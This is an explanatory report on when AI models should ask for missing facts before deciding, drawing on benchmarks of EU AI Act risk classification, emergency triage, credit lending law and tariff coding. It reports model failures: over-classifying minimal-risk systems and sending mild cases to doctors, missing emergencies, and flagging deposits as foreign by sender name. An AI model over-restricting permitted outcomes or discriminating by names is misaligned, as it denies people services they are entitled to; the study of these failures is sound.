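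The low scores are also hard to interpret. The model put about 70 of the 99 minimal-risk systems in a higher tier. Some of this apparent overcaution may come from the labels, because Davvetas and colleagues defined the limited tier partly by Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. They present the test as a demonstration and say that legal experts still need to validate the scenarios.

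Newer models know the Act well. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) wrote 110 questions about it, each with a list of points that a correct answer must contain. GPT-5.5 covered every required point in about 89% of its answers when it could retrieve excerpts from the law. Current models are therefore less likely than older ones to struggle mainly because they don't know the Act's tests.

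Systems most often failed the question of whether AI that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The answer key required a clear "no", which eight systems failed to give in 45 of 48 judgments. Many of them said "not necessarily", which the key explicitly counted as wrong. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that this result may partly reflect the key writer's preference.

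"Not necessarily" is arguably the better answer. Deduplication normally falls under the exception for narrow procedural tasks, but the exception does not apply if the system also profiles people. Under the Commission's draft, it also does not cover functions that structure information in ways that materially influence individual decisions. A model trained to match this answer key would learn to give the tier without asking about either fact.

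Other hedged answers in the same benchmark deserved to fail. One question was about a company that uses a language model to estimate whether customers' payment confirmations have arrived by email. In one run, GPT-5.5 replied that this wouldn't normally be high-risk "unless it falls within a high-risk category". That caveat applies to every system and gives the user nothing to check. A caveat such as "unless you also use it to score customers' creditworthiness" would have identified the fact that mattered.

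Virgolin and colleagues describe three earlier benchmarks on the Act: the one by Davvetas and colleagues, a set of multiple-choice questions, and a comparison between models' and lawyers' assessments of technical documents. As described, none tests what a model does with an incomplete account of a system. The 339 scenarios could be adapted to test this by deleting the intended use and letting the model reply with a question.

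## When should a triage assistant ask before naming a level of care?

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does it within minutes of arrival and may know only the patient's main complaint and a few measurements. Many departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The nurse first decides whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention. If so, the patient is level 1, and staff start treatment without a longer interview. Otherwise the nurse looks for a high-risk situation, new confusion, or severe pain or distress, any of which usually means level 2. Only patients with none of these get the slower assessment, in which the nurse estimates how many tests and treatments they will need and checks their vital signs.

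Nurses on telephone advice lines often follow written protocols whose questions run from the most dangerous possibility to the least. The first "yes" determines the level of care.

A triage interview is therefore much narrower than a full medical history. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) describes its aim as finding the information most relevant to a patient's priority in the little time available. The paper cites a study of more than five million US emergency visits in which, by that study's definition, about 32% of patients got the wrong triage level but only about 3% got one that was too low. Erring mostly toward caution makes sense when missing a real danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, as it was for the balconies.

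### When a question does harm

In the balcony example, a question did 1 unit of harm whether or not the crack was dangerous. A medical question does the most harm in a real emergency, because it delays treatment and the person may soon be too ill to reply. Suppose a missed emergency does 100 units of harm, a needless trip to the hospital does 10, and a question does 1, as before, but asking first does a further 15 if the patient does have an emergency. If answers are truthful, asking before advising is now worthwhile only when the chance of an emergency is between about 1% and 36%. Without the harm from delay, the upper limit was 90%. Above 36%, the assistant should send the person to the hospital without waiting for an answer.

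A danger sign in the first message often puts the chance well above such a limit. If someone writes that their father's face is drooping and he can't lift one arm, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance, even though it doesn't know his age or medications. Doctors will want to know when the symptoms began, since that affects how they treat a stroke, but no answer would make it safe to wait. The assistant can still ask about it once the ambulance is on its way.

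### Cases that unfold in stages

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether models ask for information at the right moment. Its 500 cases were built from online consultations, simulated doctor's appointments, and patients' messages paired with clinicians' follow-up questions. Each case presents the patient's account in one to three stages (1,059 in total). At each stage, the right action is to ask for information, advise self-care or monitoring, recommend non-urgent professional care, or recommend urgent care (the same day or sooner).

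The right action can change as the patient says more. If a patient says only "I feel dizzy," the assistant should ask for more information. If she then reports weakness on one side of her body, it should recommend emergency care. If she instead says she skipped a meal and recovered quickly, and she has no danger signs, self-care advice may be enough.

The researchers scored 11 models on 123 cases held back for testing, which had 269 stages in total. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini Pro and two specialized medical models. Each model answered once with only the patient's words and once with a short instruction to be brief and safe, give the patient the next action, and ask targeted questions only when it needed more information to choose that action.

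The average percentages of correct actions were:

| Right action | Stages | No instruction | Short instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | 74 | 19.0 | 33.5 |
| Self-care or monitoring | 49 | 54.7 | 45.3 |
| Non-urgent professional care | 95 | 47.8 | 73.4 |
| Urgent care | 51 | 72.9 | 75.8 |

Models were worst at asking, even when the instruction explicitly allowed questions. Their most common mistake was to recommend non-urgent care too early. They did this in 35% of the decisions that called for a question, and in 42% when given the instruction. Someone who is told to book an appointment may close the chat before the assistant learns the fact that would have shown whether they needed urgent care or could stay at home.

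The ask rates of 19.0% and 33.5% exclude replies that asked a question but also recommended care now, because the researchers counted those as recommending care. Under this definition, ask precision rose from 34% to 72% with the instruction. The models' questions were then mostly necessary, but the models still skipped about two-thirds of the questions they needed to ask.

The models also made different kinds of errors. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the urgent stages, but it recommended professional care in 57% of the stages that called for a question or self-care. Gemini Pro did that in 15%, but it failed to recommend professional care in 64% of the stages that needed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score with the instruction, yet its rate of missed urgent cases rose from 16% to 24%. A developer who chose a model by its overall score could therefore choose one that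 misses more emergencies.

Models were more accurate at the final stage of a case, when they had the most information. On the 62 public test cases, accuracy with the instruction averaged 58.4% across all stages and 73.9% at the final stage alone. Without the instruction, the figures were 46.5% and 59.2%. Hua and colleagues caution that scoring only the final stage also changes the mix of correct actions. Nearly all the stages that call for a question are opening ones, so this scoring leaves out most of the decisions that models find hardest. Across the 269 test stages, accuracy with the instruction was already 67% where the patient had given enough information, which suggests that the changed mix accounts for much of the increase.

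### A reply to "I feel dizzy"

In May 2026, Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 with extended thinking). ChatGPT began with self-care advice to sit or lie down, sip water, and eat something light. It then told the user to call 911 if the dizziness was new or severe, or came with any of twelve other signs, such as chest pain or trouble speaking. It listed common causes and ended by asking whether the room was spinning and whether the user had eaten, had certain danger signs, and could walk steadily.

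All of this is relevant, but the user gets three instructions at once: treat this at home, call an ambulance, and answer some questions. A dizzy person has to work out which one applies. The word "new" makes this harder, because many people who send this message have probably only just started to feel dizzy, and they would all go to the hospital if they took the advice literally.

The list of emergency signs gives some protection to a person who never replies, which a question alone doesn't. Under the benchmark's rules, a reply can warn about signs the patient hasn't reported and still count as asking. The problem with ChatGPT's reply was its length and order. A reply closer to a nurse's protocol would be: "Sit down. Do you have chest pain, a severe headache, weakness on one side, or trouble speaking or walking? If so, call an ambulance now. If not, when did this start?"

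### How far to trust these figures

GPT-5.5 rewrote the source material into staged cases. A doctoral student in public health screened the cases that the review process flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that required clinical judgment. The simulated patients are more cooperative than many real ones, who may leave out details, answer indirectly or refuse care. Nearly every "ask" label was based on the researchers' view of what was missing rather than on a clinician's direct recommendation. A clinician might think a vague, lingering complaint justifies an appointment however the patient answers the questions.

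GPT-5.5 also coded the replies, including its own. Two reviewers checked 120 of its codes; one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%. The second reviewer disagreed especially often on replies that were cut off or began with questions, and these disagreements could affect the ask rate.

Some of those cut-offs happened because models could write only 300 tokens, or about 225 words. Hua and colleagues estimate that this limit may have hurt the scores of up to 9% of all replies, and 14% of those without the instruction. It could cut off questions that a model left until the end, as ChatGPT did. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they probably don't explain why models chose correctly in 76% of urgent stages and only 34% of those that needed a question.

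### Asking about the right thing

A patient may not know which fact is decisive. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and who only later mentions having diabetes, skipping an insulin injection and breathing strangely. Together, these facts suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. When the researchers sent only the opening complaint to ChatGPT, it gave advice on fluids and bland food, then asked several questions, including one about major medical conditions and one about what the person had eaten that might have caused the problem. The question about food could reinforce the person's mistaken explanation.

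The researchers wrote four cases of this kind and ran them in July 2026 on models meant to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None did so when instructed to start with the few questions most likely to change the urgency. But the instruction didn't reliably lead the models to ask the decisive question. Only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, compared with none without the instruction.

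When the opening message was just "chest hurt", all three models listed emergency signs and asked questions, even without the instruction. Four cases with one run of each are too few to measure this behavior, but they suggest that models question people more readily when a complaint sounds alarming. An unstated fact can matter even more when the complaint sounds harmless.

Zhu and colleagues studied longer interviews. They turned the records of 4,041 emergency department visits into simulated patients. A model acting as the triage clinician received the patient's initial vital signs and some earlier records, then had up to ten exchanges with the patient to learn more. The simulated patient answered from facts in the record that the model hadn't received, such as symptoms and current medication.

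The 11 models tested included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which are close to the newest available. All asked mainly about the reason for the visit, symptom details, and pain. Each had obtained about 19% of the hidden facts after two exchanges and about 53% after six. The models differed more after ten, with totals from 58% to 68%. By then, GPT-5.6 had obtained 54% of the facts about medical history and medication, and Claude Fable 5 had obtained 51%. Some of the missing facts would have made no difference, since the average record contained seven about medication alone, but this category also includes facts as important as a skipped insulin injection.

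The researchers measured what the answers revealed about urgency by giving the facts gathered so far to a fixed statistical classifier, which predicted the level that the hospital had recorded. In the original set of simulated interviews, the classifier started with about 2.3 bits of uncertainty, the same as if all five levels were equally likely. After ten exchanges, it had 1.5 bits left and predicted the recorded level 59% of the time. Always choosing the most common level would have been right 42% of the time. The researchers didn't report how often an answer moved a patient from one level to another.

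The later questions were less useful. When GPT-5.6 asked the questions, the classifier's uncertainty fell by 0.30 bits between the second and sixth exchanges, but by only 0.09 bits between the sixth and tenth. Those last four exchanges still revealed 12% of the hidden facts, so a model that tries to collect as many facts as possible will keep asking after the answers have mostly stopped affecting the patient's priority. In a busy department, the extra questions also delay the next patient.

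Asking a question helps only if the model uses the answer. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models performing triage in stages keep relying on the patient's main complaint and fail to integrate later evidence.

### Missing facts or poor judgment?

Zhu and colleagues also gave all 11 models the same completed interviews and asked for a level. GPT-5.6 chose a level less urgent than the recorded one in 37% of cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 41%. The models hadn't conducted these interviews, so their own questioning can't explain the errors. Missing information may explain some of them, because the interviews left out some facts and a nurse also sees the patient. Some of the recorded levels may also be wrong, since emergency departments often assign the wrong one. Even so, better questions alone would be unlikely to fix error rates this high.

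In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health service within days of its launch in January 2026. They wrote 60 case descriptions and presented each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassurance. In 51.6% of responses to clear emergencies, the service recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department immediately.

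That percentage is 33 of 64 responses, all to four descriptions of two conditions. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the errors and diabetic ketoacidosis for the other five. In a separate test of stroke and three other textbook emergencies, the service made no such error in 128 responses. The study shows a serious weakness with some emergencies, but it can't establish that the service misses half of all emergencies.

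Its design helps separate missing facts from poor judgment, because every case came in two forms. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and test results. The added findings didn't help with the emergencies. The service chose too low a level of care in 47% of responses without the findings and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In one asthma case, it recognized the decisive fact, that the patient's rising carbon dioxide was an early sign of inadequate breathing, but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

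Missing facts mattered much more for cases that patients could safely manage at home. The service recommended too much care in 95% of responses without the extra findings and 34% with them. For example, it sent a man with a mild sore throat to a doctor in 13 of 16 responses when the description included no test result for strep, a bacterial throat infection. It never did so when the description included a negative result. But asking him could have produced that result only if he had already taken the test.

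Extra facts could also make the response worse. For one patient who reported suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the description had no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results. Those results did not reduce the danger to the patient.

### When the test forbids a question

The service couldn't have asked for any of these facts. Its prompt told it to choose a level even if it would normally ask a clarifying question, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same 60 descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the format. On the four emergency descriptions, the models chose too low a level in 17% of responses with the original prompt. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote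 the descriptions as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely, and 21% when the models had to answer those messages with a single letter.

Many of the apparent errors in the free answers were conditional answers. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones (the acids that build up) immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scoring counted only the main recommendation, so these answers were often marked wrong. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of free answers made the level of care depend on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that these replies open a conversation and that a test with one message per case can't show how it would end.

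Other triage tests have the same restriction. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) acknowledge that patients' messages often omit a symptom's duration or severity. Their guidelines let annotators flag a message as lacking information, but the model still has to assign it one of four levels of care.

The newer models handled the asthma case differently. When they had to pick a level, they chose the emergency department in all 24 responses with test results but in only 6 of the 24 without them. The test results were therefore decisive for these models, whereas ChatGPT Health had usually underrated the attack even with them. The physician who reviewed the replies didn't agree that the emergency department was the only acceptable choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences, so some of the 51.6%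 may reflect disagreement among doctors.

Other recent results show that models still under-triage, some much more often than others. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* collected 50 responses from each model to high-risk respiratory scenarios. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 8% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

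### What people leave out

Researchers wrote most of the patients' messages in these studies. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had members of the public write them. In 2024, they randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever sources they would normally use. Participants read about a medical situation, imagined they were the patient, and decided what level of care they needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms.

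When the models received the full scenario directly, they chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the models did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people using their normal sources. Putting a person in the conversation therefore lowered accuracy by at least 12 percentage points, but most of the errors did not depend on a person leaving out facts, since the models were wrong in about 44% of cases even with complete facts.

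The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Missing facts were one cause. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with an incomplete description. In seven of these, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A good question might have helped in the other nine.

But asking could have prevented only part of the loss. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the participant received the right suggestion and at least 34 were lost afterward. Participants often failed to choose the correct suggestion from several. Models could also give inconsistent advice on nearly identical facts. Two people sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency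 care while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

These three models are old, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current models are. The participants' omissions are more likely to persist, because a newer model doesn't give its users more medical knowledge.

### Does it help to tell a model to ask?

An early benchmark, *MediQ* (2024), gave models incomplete descriptions of patients and let them question a simulated patient before answering. Simply telling the models to ask questions lowered their accuracy. This can happen when a model asks about the wrong things or fails to use the answers.

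More recent results are better, although they come from different tasks. The short instruction in CARE-Bench improved the overall scores of 10 of the 11 models. On average, the models asked in more of the stages that needed a question, and a larger share of their questions were necessary. With the instruction in the vomiting case, the questions came before the advice. Liu and colleagues found that training a small model to recognize when to stop asking also helped. These approaches give the model some guidance about when to ask, which a general instruction to ask questions does not.

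Deciding what to ask is still difficult. Neither CARE-Bench's instruction nor the one in the vomiting case listed the illnesses and medicines that can make a particular complaint dangerous, though nurses' protocols often do. A checklist helped in the Colorado unemployment cases, and a triage assistant might likewise benefit from a protocol that requires it to ask every vomiting patient about diabetes and insulin before suggesting toast and rest.

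## What may a lender ask, and what may it infer?

A triage assistant can ask about any fact that bears on the patient's safety. A lender's assistant has less freedom, because US and European law restrict questions about traits such as religion and ethnic origin. A model can still infer such traits from a name or writing style. This may be worse than asking, because the applicant doesn't know the software has guessed and so can't correct the guess.

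### An income of "about four to five thousand"

Most of the facts a lender needs are less sensitive, but applicants often state them vaguely. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments exceed 43% of their monthly income before tax. An applicant tells the bank's assistant that she owes 1,800 a month, including the payment on the loan she wants, and earns "about four to five thousand". Her payments are 45% of her income if she earns 4,000, so she fails, but only 36% if she earns 5,000, so she passes. The lowest income at which she passes is about 4,186 (1,800 ÷ 0.43).

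An assistant that assumes the midpoint, 4,500, gets 40% and passes her. It will also pass everyone else who owes 1,800 and gives that range. If their true incomes are spread evenly between 4,000 and 5,000, about 19% of them should have failed. The share could be higher, because someone who earns 4,100 may say "four to five" to sound better off. Assuming the lower end instead would fail everyone, which is wrong for the other 81%.

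If the applicant answers truthfully, asking is better than assuming the midpoint whenever a wrong approval is more than about 5.4 times as bad as asking. One question settles the case: "What monthly income before tax does your latest payslip show?" It also clears up whether she meant her income before or after tax. "Do you earn more than 4,186?" is easier to answer, but it reveals which answer gets the loan.

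Before asking for her exact income, the assistant should calculate whether it could change the result. She would pass at any income in her range if her monthly debts were below 1,720, and fail at any income in that range if they were above 2,150. Her exact income matters only if her debts fall between those amounts.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) is a study of a company, given the name CarCorp, that collected the details of people looking for car loans. A data scientist there explained that dealers rejected anyone with a credit score below 500, but CarCorp received scores only as ranges, such as 476–525, whose midpoint is just above the cut-off. It couldn't look up exact scores because it made no lending decisions, so people had no reason to authorize a credit check. The ranges still improved its predictions of who could get financing, but a range that included scores on both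 sides of the cut-off couldn't show whether a particular person was above or below it.

### Incomplete applications in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in US lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender that receives an incomplete application has 30 days to make a decision or, if the applicant could supply what is missing, send a written notice of incompleteness. The notice must specify the information needed, set a reasonable deadline, and warn that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application. If the applicant supplies the information in time, the lender must make a decision.

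An assistant may first ask for the missing fact in conversation, but if the application stays incomplete, the lender must still send a written notice or a decision within the 30 days. A notice that says only "your application is incomplete" would not meet the requirement. "Please send us your latest payslip by 15 January" would tell the applicant what to send and by when.

The official comments on the rule draw a distinction similar to the one between decisive facts and other missing facts. A lender without enough data to decide may refuse because the application is incomplete. If it has enough data to decide despite a missing fact, it may do so, but it can't give the missing fact as its reason for refusing. With debts of 2,200 a month, the applicant fails at any income in her range, so the lender must cite her debts or income rather than the missing payslip. With debts of 1,800, the lender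 needs the payslip. If she never sends it, the lender can close her application, but her silence doesn't show that she earns too little. Michigan's unemployment agency drew a much harsher conclusion from silence when it treated unanswered questionnaires as evidence of fraud.

Turning someone down too early in a chat can also have legal consequences. Before filling in any form, a customer may ask a bank's assistant whether she would qualify for credit. If the assistant evaluates her situation and tells her the bank wouldn't approve her, the bank may have denied an application under Regulation B and owe her a formal notice.

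A refusal notice must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her how to obtain them. Citing "internal standards" or a failing score isn't enough, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If an assistant refused her based on an assumed income of 4,000, the lender would be citing an income it had never established.

These requirements appear to have survived the latest changes to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists no change to notices of incompleteness or to the reasons a lender must give. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that in May 2025 the agency withdrew two circulars on explaining refusals, one specifically about complex algorithms, but the duty to give specific reasons remains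 because it comes from the regulation itself.

Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks there will have to show customers all the data AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors. An applicant could then find an assumed income of 4,000 and object to it.

### Questions a US lender may not ask

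Regulation B lets a lender request any information about a credit application except what it specifically restricts. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* contains these limits, among others:

| Subject | What the lender may ask |
|---|---|
| Race, color, religion, national origin, sex | Generally nothing, except for purposes such as legally required monitoring or a self-test for discrimination |
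| Immigration status | It may ask |
| Marital status | Generally nothing if one person applies for an unsecured loan, except in states where spouses share ownership of most property |
| Children | The number and ages of dependents and what they cost, but not plans to have children |
| Alimony and child support | Whether income comes from them, but only after explaining that the applicant needn't reveal it unless she wants it to count |

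The last row affects how the assistant should question the applicant. Suppose she earns a salary of 4,000 and receives 600 in child support. She fails on her salary alone, but with the support her debts are 39% of her income and she passes. The assistant can ask "What is your monthly salary before tax?" without giving the explanation first, but her answer would leave out the 600. "What other income do you have?" might lead her to reveal the child support, so the explanation must come before that question. The assistant could ask about her salary first and raise other income only if the salary is too low.

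Some questions a lender may ask can reveal a restricted fact. For example, a lender may ask whether anyone shares responsibility for a debt, even though the answer may show that the applicant is married. The regulation also allows inference in limited cases. A lender testing itself for discrimination may record certain traits based on surname or appearance when an applicant doesn't provide them, but it must tell applicants that it may do so when it requests the information.

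A lender whose model infers an applicant's national origin from her name hasn't asked her for it, so the restrictions on questions don't directly address the inference. Deliberately treating her worse because of it would still be discrimination. The case is harder when a model treats some groups worse although nobody intended it to. Until July 2026, Regulation B recognized *disparate impact*, under which a seemingly neutral practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group. The new version rejects such claims under the Act. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, cautions that courts may not agree.

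Ordinary financial facts can also stand in for protected traits. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies. These records may also help a lender judge whether someone can repay, so the lender can't simply ignore every fact that correlates with a protected trait.

### What European law requires

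The EU's consumer credit directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, applies from 20 November 2026. Article 18 requires lenders to assess a consumer's creditworthiness thoroughly, using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other finances. They must verify that information appropriately and may lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. When the result changes at an income of 4,186, "about four to five thousand" is hardly accurate enough, and a lender would find it difficult to defend using the midpoint.

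The directive also limits what lenders may collect. The information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan, and it may not come from social networks or include the special categories of data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such as health, religion and ethnic origin. The GDPR's principle of *data minimisation* separately requires organizations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose. Asking for too much can therefore be unlawful. For example, a payslip would establish the applicant's income. Months of bank statements might establish it too, but they could also show donations to a church or payments to a clinic.

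These limits can also apply to what a lender infers. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that the special protection covers data that reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, such as a partner's name, which may reveal someone's sexual orientation. A lender whose model infers an applicant's religion from her payments therefore can't assume that the limits don't apply just because it never asked about her religion.

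Two other rulings concern credit scoring, which the AI Act generally treats as a high-risk use of AI. In *SCHUFA* (December 2023), a lender had refused someone a loan after a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR allows such decisions only in limited circumstances and with safeguards. The same reasoning may apply to an assistant that labels applicants "high risk" for a loan officer who nearly always follows the label.

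In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their personal data. A mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. The lender could tell the applicant who owes 1,800, "We used an income of 4,000, and you would have passed at 4,187." The applicant could then see if the lender had assumed the 4,000.

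### What models infer from names and writing

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on checking mortgage applications. The models answered questions about invented bank statements and application forms, such as which deposits were unusually large. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 80.8%.

To test for bias, the researchers added deposits that differed only in the sender's name and asked the models which ones "could be of foreign origin". The models flagged 15.7% of deposits with English sender names and 74.0% of those with non-English names. Gemini, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged all 120 deposits with Arabic, Hindi or Chinese names. Across all seven models, the rate for names in those scripts was 92.4%, but it fell to 52.9% when the researchers wrote the same names in the Latin alphabet. The script alone therefore made a large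 difference, although it isn't reliable evidence of where the money came from.

The word "could" can lead a model to flag anything that isn't clearly domestic, so these rates are hard to translate into lending decisions. But a bank that requested documents for every flagged deposit would question some customers far more than others because of their contacts' names, without ever asking anyone about national origin.

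As a remedy, the researchers had the model rate its confidence in each transaction it selected, from 1 to 5, based on how many assumptions the choice needed and how strong they were. They then dropped every choice rated below 5, which improved six of the seven models and raised Gemini's score to 83.6%. The same approach might help an assistant decide when to ask for facts, since a question makes sense when a classification depends on a strong assumption.

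Writing style can matter too. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 applied for a loan of $3,064. A model approved her application in flawless English but rejected a version with frequent grammatical errors and the same finances. It gave her credit score as the reason for the rejection, though the score was identical in both versions. One pair of replies could differ by chance. But if the grammar caused the rejection, a notice that gave the credit score as the reason would omit a factor the model had used, and Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be accurate.

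More financial information may leave less room for influences such as race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports an experiment in which older open models, including Llama 3.1, set mortgage rates for applicants whose race was stated. In one comparison using short applicant descriptions, the rate differed by race in 51% of cases. The differences were generally smaller and less frequent when the descriptions included more financial facts. This doesn't show that asking for those facts would have the same effect, but it is a reason to test whether asking makes decisions fairer as well as more accurate.

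### When a field is empty

An empty field can influence a model even when it reveals nothing about the applicant. *JevRisk* (2026) used a language model called Jev to assess loan applicants, 31% of whom hadn't stated an occupation. When asked whether occupation and type of income made repayment problems likely, Jev gave a median probability of 0.21 for these applicants and 0.14 for the others. The researchers attributed the difference to the missing field, so they treated these applicants as having a typical occupation.

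The correction stops a blank from counting against applicants, but it is still an inference. Some applicants who left the field blank may have been retired, for example, and others may have skipped the question. If a US lender refused someone because of the blank, it would have to give an accurate reason, but it couldn't cite missing information if it had enough data to decide.

A model can also report that facts are missing. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 check 11 real corporate loan applications at Austria's Erste Bank against 36 rules from the bank's lending policy. The model could answer "missing information" if, for example, it lacked a number needed for a threshold. It did so in 25 of the 396 checks, mainly because the rules or applications referred to documents it couldn't open. The bank could look up the information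 in those cases, so asking the borrower would have been pointless.

The model found 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about. It missed one of the other two because an application listed the conditions of an earlier loan, and the model couldn't determine whether they also applied to the new one. It didn't flag the ambiguity, although one question to the account manager might have resolved it.

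None of these lending studies measured whether a model would ask an applicant for a missing fact, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Toles and colleagues rewrote their questions so that the models could answer them in a single turn. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) used 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that gave the applicant's income and credit score and differed only in the racial association of the name. A similar experiment could give the income as a range and count how often the model asks about it. Comparing the pairs would also show whether the model questions one group more than another.

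### Buying facts about borderline applicants

Researchers have studied buying extra data for statistical lending models, where no conversation takes place. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (2019) considers a lender with the budget to investigate only some applicants further. The lender should choose those near the approval threshold, because more information could change their result. For the same reason, asking about income is worthwhile when debts are 1,800 but not when they are 1,000.

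Some facts are also harder to obtain than others. For one set of German credit data, *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 to facts such as employment and housing, and 2 to credit history and savings. It marks personal status and foreign-worker status as sensitive. A real lender would need to account for the burden on the applicant, who may find it easy to state her savings but hard to prove them.

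*Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (2021) gives a different reason to acquire data. Its method chooses the extra feature that most improves a model's ranking of people in the group where that ranking is currently least accurate. The lender then acquires that feature for everyone, so applicants near the approval cutoff don't have to answer more questions than others. But this includes people whose result the feature can't change, and European lenders would have to justify collecting it from them under data minimisation rules.

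## Which fact should be asked for, and what if nobody can supply it?

When an applicant says she earns "about four to five thousand", the question to ask is obvious. Goods crossing a border are harder to classify because the facts that matter depend on which part of the rules applies, and the assistant is still trying to find that out.

Every product imported into the United States needs a ten-digit code from the Harmonized Tariff Schedule. According to *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025), participating countries share the first six digits and add their own endings. In 2025, several postal operators stopped sending parcels to the US, saying they couldn't assign codes and complete the customs paperwork.

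The codes form a tree with more than 30,000 nodes on five levels. A classifier first picks a broad chapter, such as confectionery or pharmaceuticals, and then narrows it down. If it picks the wrong chapter, the final code will be wrong however good its later choices are.

### Cough drops

*Knowing When to Ask* (Gao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can ask a question at any step. At each node, the model lists its most promising next actions, such as following a branch, going back or asking a question, and scores each one from 0 to 100. If asking scores at least 10, the system asks, even when a branch has a higher score. It then adds the answer to the description, and the model scores the actions again.

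One product was a sugar cough drop containing 10 mg of menthol, which could be a medicine or a sweet. Without the scoring, the model treated the dosage as evidence of a medicine and chose the pharmaceuticals branch. With the scoring, asking a question scored 68 and the best branch scored 31, so the system asked whether the drops came in measured doses or were packaged for retail sale as a medicament. The answer was that they were confectionery, and the system took the right branch.

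The researchers tested the method on 1,181 products from US customs rulings. Claude Opus 4.6 got all ten digits right for 67.0% of products, up from 50.8%. It asked 2.4 questions per product, up from 0.4, and 74% of its questions were useful, up from 50%. A question counted as useful if the model's next step down the tree was correct. When the researchers lowered the threshold from 10 to 1, the model asked 5.9 questions per product, but only 62% were useful and accuracy fell.

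Scoring the actions without letting the model ask didn't help. Telling the model to ask when unsure raised accuracy only to 52.0%. Having it ask whenever three sampled actions disagreed raised accuracy to 59.5%, but needed nearly twice as many model calls as the scoring method.

The usefulness figures overstate how useful the questions were, because the next step can be correct even when the answer didn't help. When the reply was that the information was unavailable, the next step was still correct 64% of the time.

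### Who was answering?

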